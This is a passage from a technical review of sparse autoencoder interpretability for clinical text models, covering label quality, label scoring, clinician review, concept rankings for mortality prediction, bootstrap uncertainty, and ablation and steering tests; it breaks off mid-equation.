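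One latent in Gemma-2-2B was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In the discharge summaries, it was active on aortic valve replacements, mitral valve replacements and tube changes. Ahsan and Wallace gave another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, the ten clinical contexts that activated the latent most strongly and ten that did not activate it. The new label described medical procedures and replacements, often of valves or other devices. A second latent's label changed from highway development to vascular access, dialysis and blood flow, and "bypass" was one of the words that activated it. A third latent's label changed from stock management to administrative work such as scheduling and discharge.

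The original labels had some basis. Replacing a heart valve and replacing a car part have something in common, and the latent may represent that shared idea. If so, the clinical label is narrower than the latent, but it is more useful to someone reading discharge notes, who won't see the automotive examples.

Labels written at one hospital may need the same treatment at the next, because templates and abbreviations differ. In Bouchacourt and Brison's study, a language model used each label to predict whether a latent would be active on a new text. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.44 on the collection the labels came from, but fell to between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical collections.

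### How CAST labels its latents

Mu and Chen gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive Google language model, the ten contexts that activated each latent most strongly, along with their activation values. They included no contexts where the latent was inactive or only moderately active. For each latent, the model returned a one- or two-sentence description, a category and a judgement of whether the concept was related to death within 30 days. The seven categories included clinical concepts, formatting artifacts and de-identification artifacts.

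For diagnoses, the model also supplied five medical search terms. Software used these to retrieve candidate codes from the ICD-10-CM database, the American version of the international classification of diseases, and the model could choose only from those candidates. It therefore could not invent a code, but it could still choose the wrong one. For latents that detect formatting, the model was instructed to draw search terms from whatever medical context was visible, so a latent for line breaks could receive the code of a disease mentioned nearby. Codes can also be more specific than the evidence, as with the latent listed as COPD exacerbation, whose description mentions only new or worsening symptoms. Between 48% and 58% of latents received at least one code, depending on the encoder, layer and type of SAE.

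Mu and Chen ran the procedure three times for each latent and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of pairs of runs that agree, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance given how common each answer is. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For ClinicalBERT with a TopK SAE at layer 11, all three runs gave the same answer about mortality for 87.5% of latents. In a two-to-one split, one pair out of three agrees, so

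$$\bar P = 0.875 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.125 = 0.917 .$$

The final labels called 79.2% of these latents mortality-related. If each run gave that answer at that rate by chance,

$$P_e = 0.792^2 + 0.208^2 = 0.671, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.917-0.671}{1-0.671} \approx 0.75,$$

which matches the published 0.746. Across all configurations, kappa was between 0.71 and 0.75 for the mortality judgement and between 0.75 and 0.81 for artifacts.

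These figures measure consistency, which is only weak evidence that the labels are correct. The three runs used the same model, prompt and ten contexts, with only a little randomness in the output. If the contexts are misleading, or the model misreads an abbreviation, all three runs will probably make the same mistake and be counted as unanimous.

The prompt may have introduced a shared error of this kind. Mu and Chen told the model that the classifier predicts death within 30 days, then asked whether each latent was related to mortality. The model labelled 71% to 80% of latents as related. Yet the SAEs describe layers that had not been trained on the mortality task, so their latents had not been selected for relevance to it. Almost any clinical finding has some connection with the risk of death, and a model asked to look for a connection will usually find one. The high figure may also partly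 reflect the amount of serious illness in the corpus. A neutral prompt, or one that named a different outcome such as readmission, would show how much of the figure depends on the wording.

This judgement affects the classifier as well as the labels. CAST suppresses a latent only if it is labelled an artifact in all three runs and mortality-related in none, so a prompt that encourages "yes" answers leaves more artifacts in place. Of the latents labelled an artifact in at least one run, only 44% to 51% met the rule. Mu and Chen chose a strict rule to avoid removing useful clinical information, but about half of the suspected artifacts can still influence predictions, and some may appear in a ranked list under a clinical-sounding name.

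Records not used in the labelling can provide an independent check. If a latent is labelled with the code for acute kidney failure, it should be more active in the notes of patients whose hospital records include that code. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* used a similar check on a model of coded health records and found that the model's latents aligned with groups of diagnoses held out for the test. It also found that the model organised clinical concepts differently from ICD. If that is also true of models that read notes, some latents will not match any ICD code well, and a pipeline that searches for a code will tend to assign the closest one.

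### Scoring a label on unseen text

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis about a latent's behaviour. They rate the evidence for a label as weak if it comes only from selected activating examples, moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen text, including passages where the latent is inactive, and stronger if the label also holds up on close negatives and separates the latent from similar ones. Mu and Chen report agreement between runs but no score on unseen text, so the evidence for their labels is weak by this standard.

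Scoring works by giving a second language model the label and some new passages. In the variant called detection, the model decides whether each passage fits the label, and its answers are compared with the latent's actual activity. Fuzzing marks particular words in each passage and asks whether those words fit. Paulo and colleagues compared five methods with human ratings of 81 labels:

| Method | What the scoring model does | Correlation with human ratings |
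|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked words fit the label | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Judges whether the whole passage fits | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Measures how far the label makes the passage more predictable | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Compares a vector for the label with one for the passage | 0.32 |

Comparing a label's fuzzing and detection scores can reveal what is wrong with it. One latent was active on "is" in formal explanations, and its label described verbs that link a subject to further information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it identified the right words, but only 0.43 on detection because it was too vague about the passages in which those words activate the latent.

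In tests with equal numbers of activating and silent passages, a random label has a detection score of about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues' labels had a median score of 0.74 to 0.76, depending on the text. They estimate that detection scoring with Llama costs $588 per 100,000 latents. At that rate, a dictionary of 8,192 latents would cost about $48, so cost is not a good reason to leave out the scoring.

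A single accuracy figure hides a difference that matters to clinicians. Suppose that a latent is active in 1% of passages, and that its label fits 80% of those passages and 5% of the silent ones. A balanced test would give an accuracy of 87.5%. In 10,000 passages from real notes, however, the label would fit 80 of the 100 activating passages and 495 of the 9,900 silent ones:

$$P(\text{label fits}\mid\text{active}) = \frac{80}{100} = 80\%, \qquad P(\text{active}\mid\text{label fits}) = \frac{80}{575} \approx 14\% .$$

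A doctor who sees the concept on a patient's list relies on the first number, which is how often the label describes the text when the latent is active. In this example, it is 80%. A doctor who finds the concept missing from the list may infer that the note does not mention it, but the second number shows that this is weak evidence. The latent is inactive on 495 of the 575 passages that fit the label, so its inactivity raises the chance that a passage does not fit only from about 94% to 95%. Researchers could report both numbers, and give the first separately for each activation band, since labels tend to fit weaker activations less well.

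High scores should also be checked against a control. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs for language models with random weights scored about as well as SAEs for trained models in several settings. A label can therefore predict activation by describing patterns already in the text, whether or not the model has learned anything. Running the same pipeline on an untrained copy of the clinical encoder would show how much of a score comes from those patterns.

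### When one label fits many latents

A high detection score shows that a label fits its latent, but not that it fits that latent better than others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined human-written labels for features of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and found one label attached to 101 features across 18 layers. The paper also proves that replacing a latent with another that fits the label equally well does not change the detection score.

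This matters most for a clinical list when a dictionary has split a concept such as heart failure into several latents that all receive the same label. If one lowers the logit and the others raise it, the list will seem contradictory. The paper addresses this with discrimination scoring, which tests whether a label can be used to distinguish its latent from others with similar descriptions.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a simple test of this type. A model looks at the images that activate a latent and ranks five descriptions, one of them correct. Random ranking would give the correct description an average rank of 3. The four wrong descriptions come from random latents, so a label as broad as "chest scan" might rank above descriptions of knees and brains. The test would be much harder if the wrong descriptions came from the latents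 whose decoder directions are most similar to that of the latent being tested.

Another approach trains the labelling model on the latents' responses. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates several labels for a latent, has a language model write text from each, and measures how strongly that text activates the latent. It then trains the labelling model to prefer labels whose text activates the latent strongly over plausible labels whose text does not. For one latent in Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia's label referred to coding syntax and web development, and text written from it did not activate the latent. The new label named the Dart programming language, and text written from it activated the latent more strongly than any recorded example.

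At one layer of the same model, the new labels scored 46% on a measure of whether text written from a label activates the latent. Neuronpedia's default labels, from the small model GPT-4o-mini, scored 21%, while labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39% and 40%. A stronger labelling model would therefore be an easy improvement to a pipeline that uses a small one, as CAST does. But the training method rewards the single highest activation a label can produce, so it may favour labels that describe a latent's strongest activations, and the labels would still need testing on mid-range activations.

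### Review by clinicians

Wu and colleagues ran an early test with a licensed physician and a medical scientist in training. Each question showed the four tokens that most activated a latent, with the surrounding text, and one random token from elsewhere. The two experts had to identify the random token, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. OpenBioLLM, a medical language model, answered the same kind of question for many more latents.

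| Dictionary | Experts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with an $L_1$ penalty | 49% | 46% |
| SAE with the SPINE training loss | 56% | 44% |
| The model's own dimensions | 45% | 39% |
| Random directions | 44% | 39% |

The experts did much better than chance on every dictionary, including the random one, which is similar to the result for random directions in BERT. The advantage of the SAEs is less certain. With 100 questions per dictionary, the 95% interval for the 12-point gap between SPINE and the random dictionary runs from about −2 to +26 points, and the 5-point gap for the other SAE could easily be chance. The language model's results cover thousands of latents, so its smaller gaps are more reliable. In about half the cases, the experts could not pick out the unrelated token when it was mixed with a latent's four strongest tokens.

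Two studies from November 2026 report better results under easier conditions. Bouchacourt and Brison asked five clinicians to predict from a label whether a latent would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, with three missed activations and no false alarms. The 30 latents came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result confirms that high scores can identify good labels but doesn't show how good labels are for the typical latent.

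In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, rated 30 labels for latents in a model of intensive care measurements. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5, and no label received the lowest mark. The clinicians agreed only weakly about which labels were better, with weighted kappas between 0.11 and 0.47 for pairs of clinicians. Six labels received a 2 or lower from at least one clinician. Some of these named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the measurements could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock. Others described protective concepts, although the example patients had mixed outcomes.

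The clinicians in that study saw the same examples as the language model that wrote the labels, so they could judge whether a label summarized those examples fairly, but not whether it would apply to other patients. Bouchacourt and Brison's clinicians predicted activation on new passages, which is a harder and more useful task.

No clinician has yet checked the CAST labels, which Mu and Chen acknowledge as a limitation. They suggest focusing expert review on the few hundred latents that most influence predictions. For each of these, reviewers could read a mixture of passages that activate the latent strongly, moderately or not at all, and write their own label before seeing the existing one, so that a plausible name does not shape what they notice.

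## Ranking concepts over a group of patients, with a published mortality ranking

A ranked list for one patient explains one prediction. To learn what the model relies on in general, an auditor has to reduce thousands of these lists to one number per latent. Most global importance scores are averages over individual cases, according to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024). But there are several ways to average, and the choice can change which concept ranks first.

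### Three averages and three orders

Let $N$ be the number of notes and $D_j$ the set of $n_j$ notes in which latent $j$ is active. The signed mean where the latent is active, the signed mean over everyone and the mean absolute value are, in that order,

$$\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in D_j} A_j(x), \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} A_j(x), \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} |A_j(x)| .$$

Suppose a group has 1,000 patients with one note each, and three latents have these scores:

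| Latent | Scores | Signed mean where active | Signed mean over everyone | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.50 in 20 patients | +0.50 | +0.010 | 0.010 |
| Q | +0.10 in 900 patients | +0.10 | +0.090 | 0.090 |
| R | +0.40 in 250 patients, −0.40 in 250 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |

Each rule puts a different latent first. The first rule gives the order P, Q, R, the second Q, P, R, and the third R, Q, P. P could be a latent for a rare and serious disease, Q one for a routine finding, and R one for metastasis whose effect reverses when the note records that metastases were ruled out.

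The signed mean where active estimates how far a latent moves the logit in a note that activates it. Multiplying it by the share of notes that activate the latent gives the signed mean over everyone, which is the latent's effect on the group's average logit. The mean absolute value measures how much the latent moves predictions, regardless of direction.

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses two of these rules. Taking the absolute value after averaging plays down features with mixed signs and would put R last, while taking it before averaging picks out the most active features regardless of sign. *AtP* also takes the absolute value before averaging, so that positive and negative effects on different prompts do not cancel. This order is safer for an auditor deciding which latents to inspect, because either signed mean would drop R from the list.

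The mean absolute value gives no direction, though, and a reader may supply one. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that a feature can be important and have no overall direction. Their example is a model whose output is

$$f(X_1, X_2) = a\,\big(X_1^2 - \mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\big) + cX_2 ,$$

where $X_1$ is symmetric around zero. If $a$ is large, $X_1$ is the more important feature, but high and low values both raise the output, so a straight line through the outputs has a slope of zero. Body temperature could behave like this in a mortality model, since fever and hypothermia are both dangerous. Kim and colleagues therefore report importance, direction, uncertainty and stability separately.

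Their example also shows why rankings built on Shapley values rarely use a signed mean. Shapley values compare each case with the average case, so in this model each feature's scores average exactly zero over the population. Mu and Chen's scores compare each note with a version without the latent, so their signed means can differ from zero.

### Which notes count as active

The average latent in the main CAST dictionaries activates about 31 times in a 4,000-token note. Many latents will be active somewhere in nearly every note, and their two signed means are almost the same.

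Weak activations can also hide a strong effect. Suppose a palliative care latent scores +1.0 in the 5% of notes that discuss palliative care, and +0.02 in another 45% where some loosely related phrase activates it slightly. The signed mean where active is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 1.0 + 0.45 \times 0.02}{0.50} \approx +0.12 ,$$

about an eighth of the effect in the notes that the label describes. A minimum activation for counting a note would remove this dilution. The opposite problem affects very rare latents, because a latent that is active in one note can top the ranking on the strength of that note. Printing $n_j$ beside each score would expose both problems.

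*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses a mortality model built on medical measurements to show how an average can hide large effects on a few people. Its plots show one dot per person for each feature, placed according to how far the feature moved that person's prediction. Many medical tests had a small average effect but sharply raised the predicted risk for a few people. No test had rare, large effects that lowered the risk. The same plot for a concept ranking would separate P from Q and show R as two clusters.

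Only about 270 of the 7,568 CAST test notes belong to patients who died within 30 days, so a mean over all the notes mostly describes predictions for survivors. An auditor worried about false alarms could compute a second ranking from the survivors the model marked as high risk.

### How uncertain the ranks are

A different sample of patients would give somewhat different averages and perhaps a different order. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, consider it reasonable to require a measure of authority for any ranking in a contentious setting. The bootstrap supplies one by treating the sample as a stand-in for the population:

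1. Store the scores in a table with a row for each note and a column for each latent.
2. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many patients as the original. Some patients will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Recompute every latent's average and rank.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. For each latent, report the range that holds the middle 95% of its ranks and the share of resamples that place it in the top ten.

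None of this requires running the model again. Sampling is by patient because some patients have several notes, and notes about the same patient are not independent evidence.

In the example above, P ranks above R by only 0.010 on the signed mean over all patients. If the two latents are active independently, the standard error of that difference is about 0.009, so R would rank above P in about one resample in seven.

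The bootstrap can overstate the certainty of a ranking when two latents are nearly tied. Suppose two latents have the same true average, but chance puts one of them 1.5 standard errors ahead in the sample. The resamples are centred on the observed gap, so about 93% of them will put that latent first, although a fresh sample would do so only half the time. Hall and Miller show that smaller resamples reduce this problem. If each resample has a tenth as many patients, the noise roughly triples and the share falls to 68%. The resample size is hard to choose because it has to be large in itself but small relative to the full sample.

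Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, use bicycle rental data to show that feature rankings can change from sample to sample. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations each. The two most common rankings appeared in 69.4% and 29.1% of the samples, and two features swapped places between them. In simulations, rank intervals taken directly from bootstrap resamples sometimes failed to cover all the true ranks at once.

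Their alternative tests every pair of features for a difference in average score, and corrects for the number of tests. With rank 1 at the top of a list of $p$ latents, the interval for latent $j$ is

$$\big[\,1 + \text{number significantly above } j,\;\; p - \text{number significantly below } j\,\big].$$

If ten latents are ranked and one of them has two others significantly above it and five significantly below it, its true rank lies between 3 and 5. In a longer ranking, the possible top ten consists of every latent whose rank interval reaches 10 or better, which may be more than ten latents.

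A dictionary of 8,192 latents has about 33.5 million pairs, so an auditor would first have to choose a smaller set of pairs to test, preferably using a separate set of patients. The paired test suits averages over all patients, but not the signed mean where active, because that mean covers a different set of notes for each latent. The bootstrap is the simpler choice for that mean.

Research on the internals of language models suggests that the uncertainty can be large. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied circuits, the sets of connections in a model that matter most for a task. In GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was typically about half the mean effect, even with exact measurements. With gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

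Méloux and colleagues then resampled the inputs, repeated the whole analysis and compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard index, the number of shared members divided by the number in either set. The index averaged 0.561. They suggest a tentative minimum of 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, for calling a circuit stable. Two top-ten lists would need to share at least nine entries to reach 0.8, since nine shared entries give 9/11, or 0.82, and eight give 8/12, or 0.67.

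The results also depended on the rule for combining inputs. For one task in a Llama model, taking the median across inputs instead of the sum reduced the overlap with a reference circuit from 0.571 to 0.086. These figures are for connections in models that generate text, so they may not carry over to latents in a clinical classifier.

Resampling patients cannot detect an error that affects every patient, such as a wrong label, and it cannot show what a retrained SAE would produce. Mu and Chen resampled their test set 10,000 times to compare classifiers' accuracy, but they report the concept scores without intervals.

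### The CAST ranking

Mu and Chen rank latents by the signed mean over the test notes in which each latent is active. They present the results for ClinicalBERT at layer 11 twice, as a short table in the main text and as a longer one in the appendix with descriptions and one example passage per latent. The two tables combined look like this, with a slash inside an example marking a line break:

| Score | SAE and latent | Name in the main table | Description in the appendix | Printed example |
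|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.21 | TopK 4415 | not listed | Soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds | "abd : soft , nt , nd , normal" |
| +0.18 | BatchTopK 1108 | Palliative care | Palliative care services | "second / round of palliative chemo" |
| +0.15 | TopK 6730 | COPD exacerbation | Worsening or new symptoms | "temp > 101.5, worsening pain , / drainage" |
| +0.13 | TopK 5454 | not listed | Anxiety | "20mg daily for depression / anxiety" |
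| +0.12 | BatchTopK 7197 | not listed | The lung, particularly cancer and masses | "lung sounds very diminished" |
| +0.09 | TopK 3294 | not listed | Improvement of clinical conditions | "area on buttocks has improved since admission" |
| +0.04 | Matryoshka 101 | Metastatic disease | not listed | none |
| +0.02 | TopK 915 | Acute kidney failure | not listed | none |
| −0.29 | BatchTopK 5888 | Ambulate independently | Ability to walk independently | "activity status : ambulatory - independent" |
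| −0.20 or −0.26 | TopK or BatchTopK 7211 | Gait/mobility status | Mobility status | the same line |
| −0.19 | TopK 6567 | Independent ambulation | Independent walking | the same line |
| −0.18 | BatchTopK 3189 | Discharge mentions | not listed | none |
| −0.13 | Matryoshka 581 | Gait/mobility status | not listed | none |
| −0.12 | TopK 1645 | not listed | Presence or absence of major procedures | "major surgical or invasive procedure :" |
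| −0.11 | BatchTopK 7643 | not listed | Integrity of bodily systems, particularly neurocognitive | "attention / concentration : grossly intact" |
| −0.07 | TopK 3082 | not listed | The word "intact" | the same line |

The effects are modest. For a patient with a predicted risk of 8%, removing a contribution of +0.18 would lower the risk to 6.8%, and removing a contribution of −0.29 would raise it to 10.4%. Removing the +0.02 for acute kidney failure would lower it to 7.9%.

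The table also mixes scores from three classifiers, one for each type of SAE. A classifier whose logits are more spread out tends to have larger scores. The +0.04 for metastatic disease with the Matryoshka SAE is therefore not directly comparable with the +0.15 for TopK 6730, and each type of SAE needs its own ranking.

### The case for a clinical reading

Mu and Chen conclude that the risk-raising concepts are plausible causes of a high prediction and that the risk-lowering ones mostly indicate recovery, especially mobility. Research on patients supports much of this. Rydingsward, Horkan and colleagues (2015), in *Functional status in ICU survivors and out of hospital outcomes*, followed 10,343 intensive care survivors whose mobility a physical therapist had assessed when they were discharged from a Boston teaching hospital. After adjustment for sex and severity of illness, the odds of dying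 within 90 days were 5.64 times as high for the quarter with the poorest function as for independent patients.

Other groups of patients show the same pattern. In *The predictive utility of functional status at discharge*, 23.5% of dependent patients and 11.6% of independent patients died within 180 days of discharge. *Ambulatory Status at Discharge Predicts Six-Month Mortality in Patients with COVID-19* reports that inability to walk at discharge multiplied the rate of death over six months by 2.65, and cancer multiplied it by 5.25. The cancer result also fits the metastatic disease latent.

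*Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* found do-not-resuscitate orders, a sign of expected death related to palliative care, in 44.2% of patients who died and 6.6% of survivors. The CAST data exclude patients discharged to a hospice, but a note that mentions palliative treatment still usually describes a seriously ill patient.

Mobility appears in the ranking with all three types of SAE. This is the ranking's best evidence that the classifiers use something real in the notes, because a quirk of one training run would be unlikely to appear three times. However, all three SAEs learned from the same notes, so they could all have picked up the same template.

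### Rows that do not fit

The soft abdomen latent has the largest positive score in either table, but it is missing from the main table. Its printed example describes a normal examination ("nt" and "nd" mean non-tender and non-distended), which should reassure a doctor. Mu and Chen describe the main table as showing the highest-magnitude scores, yet it includes +0.02 and leaves out +0.21, +0.13, +0.12 and +0.09. They may have included the Matryoshka row at +0.04 to show all three types of SAE, but that would not explain the +0.02 row, which comes from the same TopK SAE as three of the omitted latents.

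The +0.21 may arise because the abdominal examination is a routine line in the notes. The latent would then raise almost every patient's logit, and its score would shrink towards zero against an average baseline. Alternatively, the line may be more common or more detailed in the notes of sicker patients. The share of notes that activate the latent would help distinguish these explanations, but neither table includes it.

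The example for "COPD exacerbation" mentions no lung disease. It lists a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which read like advice to a surgical patient on when to seek help after discharge. The appendix description, worsening or new symptoms, fits that passage much better than the name does. The name seems to come from the ICD-10 codes that the labelling pipeline assigned to this latent, J44.1 for COPD with exacerbation and G70.01 for myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, with exacerbation. The diseases have little in common apart from the word "exacerbation", and only the COPD code appears in the main table. COPD could therefore appear in the list for a patient with healthy lungs whose note contains standard discharge advice.

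ICD codes are generally a poor match for normal findings, because most of them stand for abnormalities or other problems. The soft abdomen latent has the code for abnormal bowel sounds, although its description refers to normal ones. The independent walking latent has codes for abnormal gait and immobility. A clinician who read only the codes would infer the opposite finding.

"Improvement" raises the predicted risk by 0.09, although among patients in the Boston study who had at least a week of physical therapy, those whose function improved markedly had 64% lower odds of death than those who did not improve. The printed example concerns an area on the buttocks, which may be a pressure sore, a common injury in people who cannot move. If the latent mostly responds to healing wounds, its positive score could reflect the frailty of patients who get such wounds.

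The palliative care example is similarly ambiguous. Palliative chemotherapy aims to relieve symptoms or prolong life rather than cure the cancer, and a patient can have it without seeing a palliative care team. The latent may represent advanced cancer, palliative services or the word "palliative".

Three mobility latents share an example line that looks like a form field with a standard answer. A latent active on this line could represent the patient's ability to walk, the answer "independent", or the presence of the field. These readings overlap because a completed field contains both template text and a clinical fact. They can be distinguished when the answer is "bedbound", or when a doctor describes the patient's walking in free text.

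The same problem is clearer for TopK 1645, whose example is only a section heading. The heading can come before an operation or the word "none". The latent may still carry information about the procedure, because ClinicalBERT's state at the heading can reflect later words in the same chunk. Patients who have planned surgery may also be healthier than other intensive care patients, so a negative score could make clinical sense.

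Latent 7211 is listed differently in two tables. In the main text it belongs to the TopK SAE, scores −0.20 and has the code for abnormal gait. In the appendix it belongs to the BatchTopK SAE, scores −0.26 and has no code. These could be two separate latents, since latent numbers have meaning only within one dictionary, but a copying error is more likely because both entries represent mobility. The discrepancy does not affect the claim that mobility recurs, because the tables include another mobility latent for each type of SAE.

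### Contexts and edits that would decide

One example per latent is not enough to show whether the clinical or the documentation interpretation is right. The example for TopK 6730 may be an unusual passage from a latent that mostly responds to COPD, and the mobility latents may respond to many descriptions of walking that Mu and Chen did not print. The source of the examples is also unclear. Mu and Chen identify it as MIMIC-IV discharge notes in the appendix text, but as the SAE training corpus, which is mostly MIMIC-III, in the table caption.

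The most useful contexts would come from the test notes that produced the ranking. Each score is a sum of token contributions, so an auditor can sample passages in proportion to their share of a latent's total, with no more than one per patient. For the soft abdomen latent, this would show directly which passages add up to +0.21. Edited notes can then separate readings that occur together in real ones:

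| Latent | Contexts to collect | Edit to the note | Result that would support the printed name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ambulation | Walking described in free text, and the activity field with other answers | Change "independent" to "bedbound", or replace the field with a sentence that says the same | Activation falls with "bedbound" and survives the rewording |
| COPD exacerbation | COPD flare-ups, and discharge advice for patients without lung disease | Remove the advice and keep the COPD history, then do the reverse | Activation follows the COPD history |
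| Soft abdomen | Normal and abnormal abdominal findings, and normal findings for other organs | Change "soft" to "rigid" | Activation falls |
| Improvement | Healing wounds, and recovery from other conditions | Change "improved" to "worsened" | Activation falls for all conditions, not only wounds |
| Major procedures | The heading followed by an operation, and by "none" | Swap the two answers | Activation depends on the answer |
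| Palliative care | Palliative consultations, palliative chemotherapy, and other cancer treatment | Replace "palliative chemo" with "chemo", and add a consultation to a note without cancer | Activation follows the consultation |

For mobility, the test could use the values in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), which codes functional status in discharge summaries as independent, assisted, dependent or not documented. Comparing four versions of each note that differ only in this value would show whether the latent's activation and the logit change with the patient's ability to walk or only with whether the note mentions it. The undocumented version matters because a missing field may itself affect the prediction.

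The edited note has to remain consistent. If the activity field changes to "bedbound" but a physical therapist's entry still describes the patient climbing stairs, the model receives a contradiction that real notes rarely contain. Adding or deleting text also shifts everything after it, which can move later sentences into a different chunk. A control edit of the same length, in a line unrelated to mobility, shows how much the logit changes from this shift alone.

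## Testing whether the labelled concept drives the prediction

The statement "the COPD exacerbation raised this patient's predicted risk" requires that the mention of COPD activates the latent and that the latent raises the logit. Text examples provide evidence for the first link and ablation for the second, but a latent can pass both checks and still have a misleading name. For example, the latent that Mu and Chen call "COPD exacerbation" may well raise the logit, but discharge advice could also activate it in the notes of patients with healthy lungs.

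Three kinds of test can help show whether the labelled concept drives the prediction. Ablating the latent and comparing the result with ablating random latents shows whether it affects the prediction more than an arbitrary latent does. Steering gives some information about what the latent does, because raising it should move the output in the direction the label implies. The strongest test edits the note so that only the concept changes. Because this test starts from the text, it covers both the link from the concept to the latent and the link from the latent to the prediction.

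### Ablation against random latents

Removing almost any latent changes the logit a little, so the size of a change needs a comparison. The usual one repeats the removal with random groups of latents. Suppose a researcher tries $B$ random groups, and $k$ of them change the output at least as much as the labelled group does. If the labelled group were no different from a random one, the chance of such a result would be about

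$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}.$$

With 10 random groups, $p$ cannot fall below 0.09, even if the labelled group has the largest effect. With 99 groups, it can reach 0.01.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear positive result for Gemma-2-2B on small artificial tasks. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words, and the model has to label a new list of words. Nine latents in a TopK SAE were active on nearly all the examples. Removing these nine at the last token reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on questions the model had originally answered correctly. Removing control groups of nine latents with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average across twenty groups.

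The clinical results are much weaker. In an ablation test on their medical coding model, Wu and colleagues removed latents from the words that label attention had highlighted. They then measured how far the probability of the most likely diagnosis code fell and how much the probabilities of all the other codes changed in total. A selective edit would produce a high ratio of the first change to the second. They ran the same test with other ways of splitting up a state, including principal components, which are the directions along which the states vary most.

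| Removed from the highlighted words | Fall in the top code | Total change in other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents ($L_1$ penalty) | 0.837 | 2.568 | 0.326 |
| SAE latents (SPINE loss) | 0.862 | 2.703 | 0.319 |
| Principal components | 0.834 | 2.628 | 0.318 |
| The whole token | 0.834 | 2.640 | 0.316 |
| The model's own dimensions | 0.575 | 2.105 | 0.273 |
| Random directions | 0.845 | 387.901 | 0.002 |

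The better SAE beats deletion of the whole token by only 3%. One likely reason is that removing a token's active latents leaves little except the offset and the residual, which is close to deleting the token. Most of the selectivity came from label attention. When Wu and colleagues removed latents from every token instead of only the highlighted ones, the ratio fell to 0.005 for the $L_1$ SAE and 0.061 for SPINE. The very low ratio for random directions is also limited evidence, because a total change 150 times as large suggests that the random edits were much bigger than the others.

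The warfarin experiment by Sainsbury and colleagues had a better control. An earlier paper reported an association of +0.052 between warfarin and INR, the clotting measure, in the histories their model generates. If the INR label is right, weakening or removing the INR latents should reduce this figure. They tested each edit over 200 patients, with 200 generated samples per arm. As a control, they repeated each edit on 10 to 20 random sets with the same number of latents.

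| Edit | INR latents | Random sets, mean | Random sets, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, whole states replaced by copies | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, only the latents changed | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, only the latents changed | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, amplified attenuation | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

No targeted effect fell outside its random range, although two lie at the edge. With so few random sets, $p$ could not have fallen much below 0.05, so the experiment had little power to confirm the label. The last row also shows why an edit should be judged against a control. Random latents changed the original association by −0.055 on average, which is about enough to cancel it. The targeted change of −0.140 is nearly three times the size of that association, yet without a control it would look like strong support for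 the INR label.

### Steering

In steering, a researcher raises a latent above its natural value, or switches it on where it was inactive. Wu and colleagues gave their coding model an input made entirely of padding tokens, which carry no text, and set one latent at a time to an activation of 50. They counted a code as flipped if its probability rose by at least 0.5. Latents from the SPINE SAE together flipped 3,681 codes, effectively all the codes in the model. Random directions flipped the same number, and latents from the $L_1$ SAE flipped 3,449.

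The number of flips is therefore no reason to prefer latents to random directions, but which codes flipped is more informative. Wu and colleagues linked each clamped latent to the codes it raised most, then used these links to repeat their test on highlighted function words such as "and". The links from SPINE matched 89% of the words to the right code, compared with 26% for random directions. For the $L_1$ SAE, the figure was 91% when the links came from removing latents and 55% when they came from clamping them. Removing and clamping an $L_1$ latent therefore often affected different codes, so a label based on one intervention may not describe the effect of the other.

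Ahsan and Wallace trained a simple classifier to predict whether a patient was Black or white from the latents active on the patient's discharge summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the classifier also had to use other signs. In both Gemma-2 models, the most predictive latent is active on "Black" and "African-American". It is also active on conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), and on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent with a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, a larger model from OpenAI.

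To steer with this latent, they added a multiple of the largest activation at each token:

$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha\, z_{\max},$$

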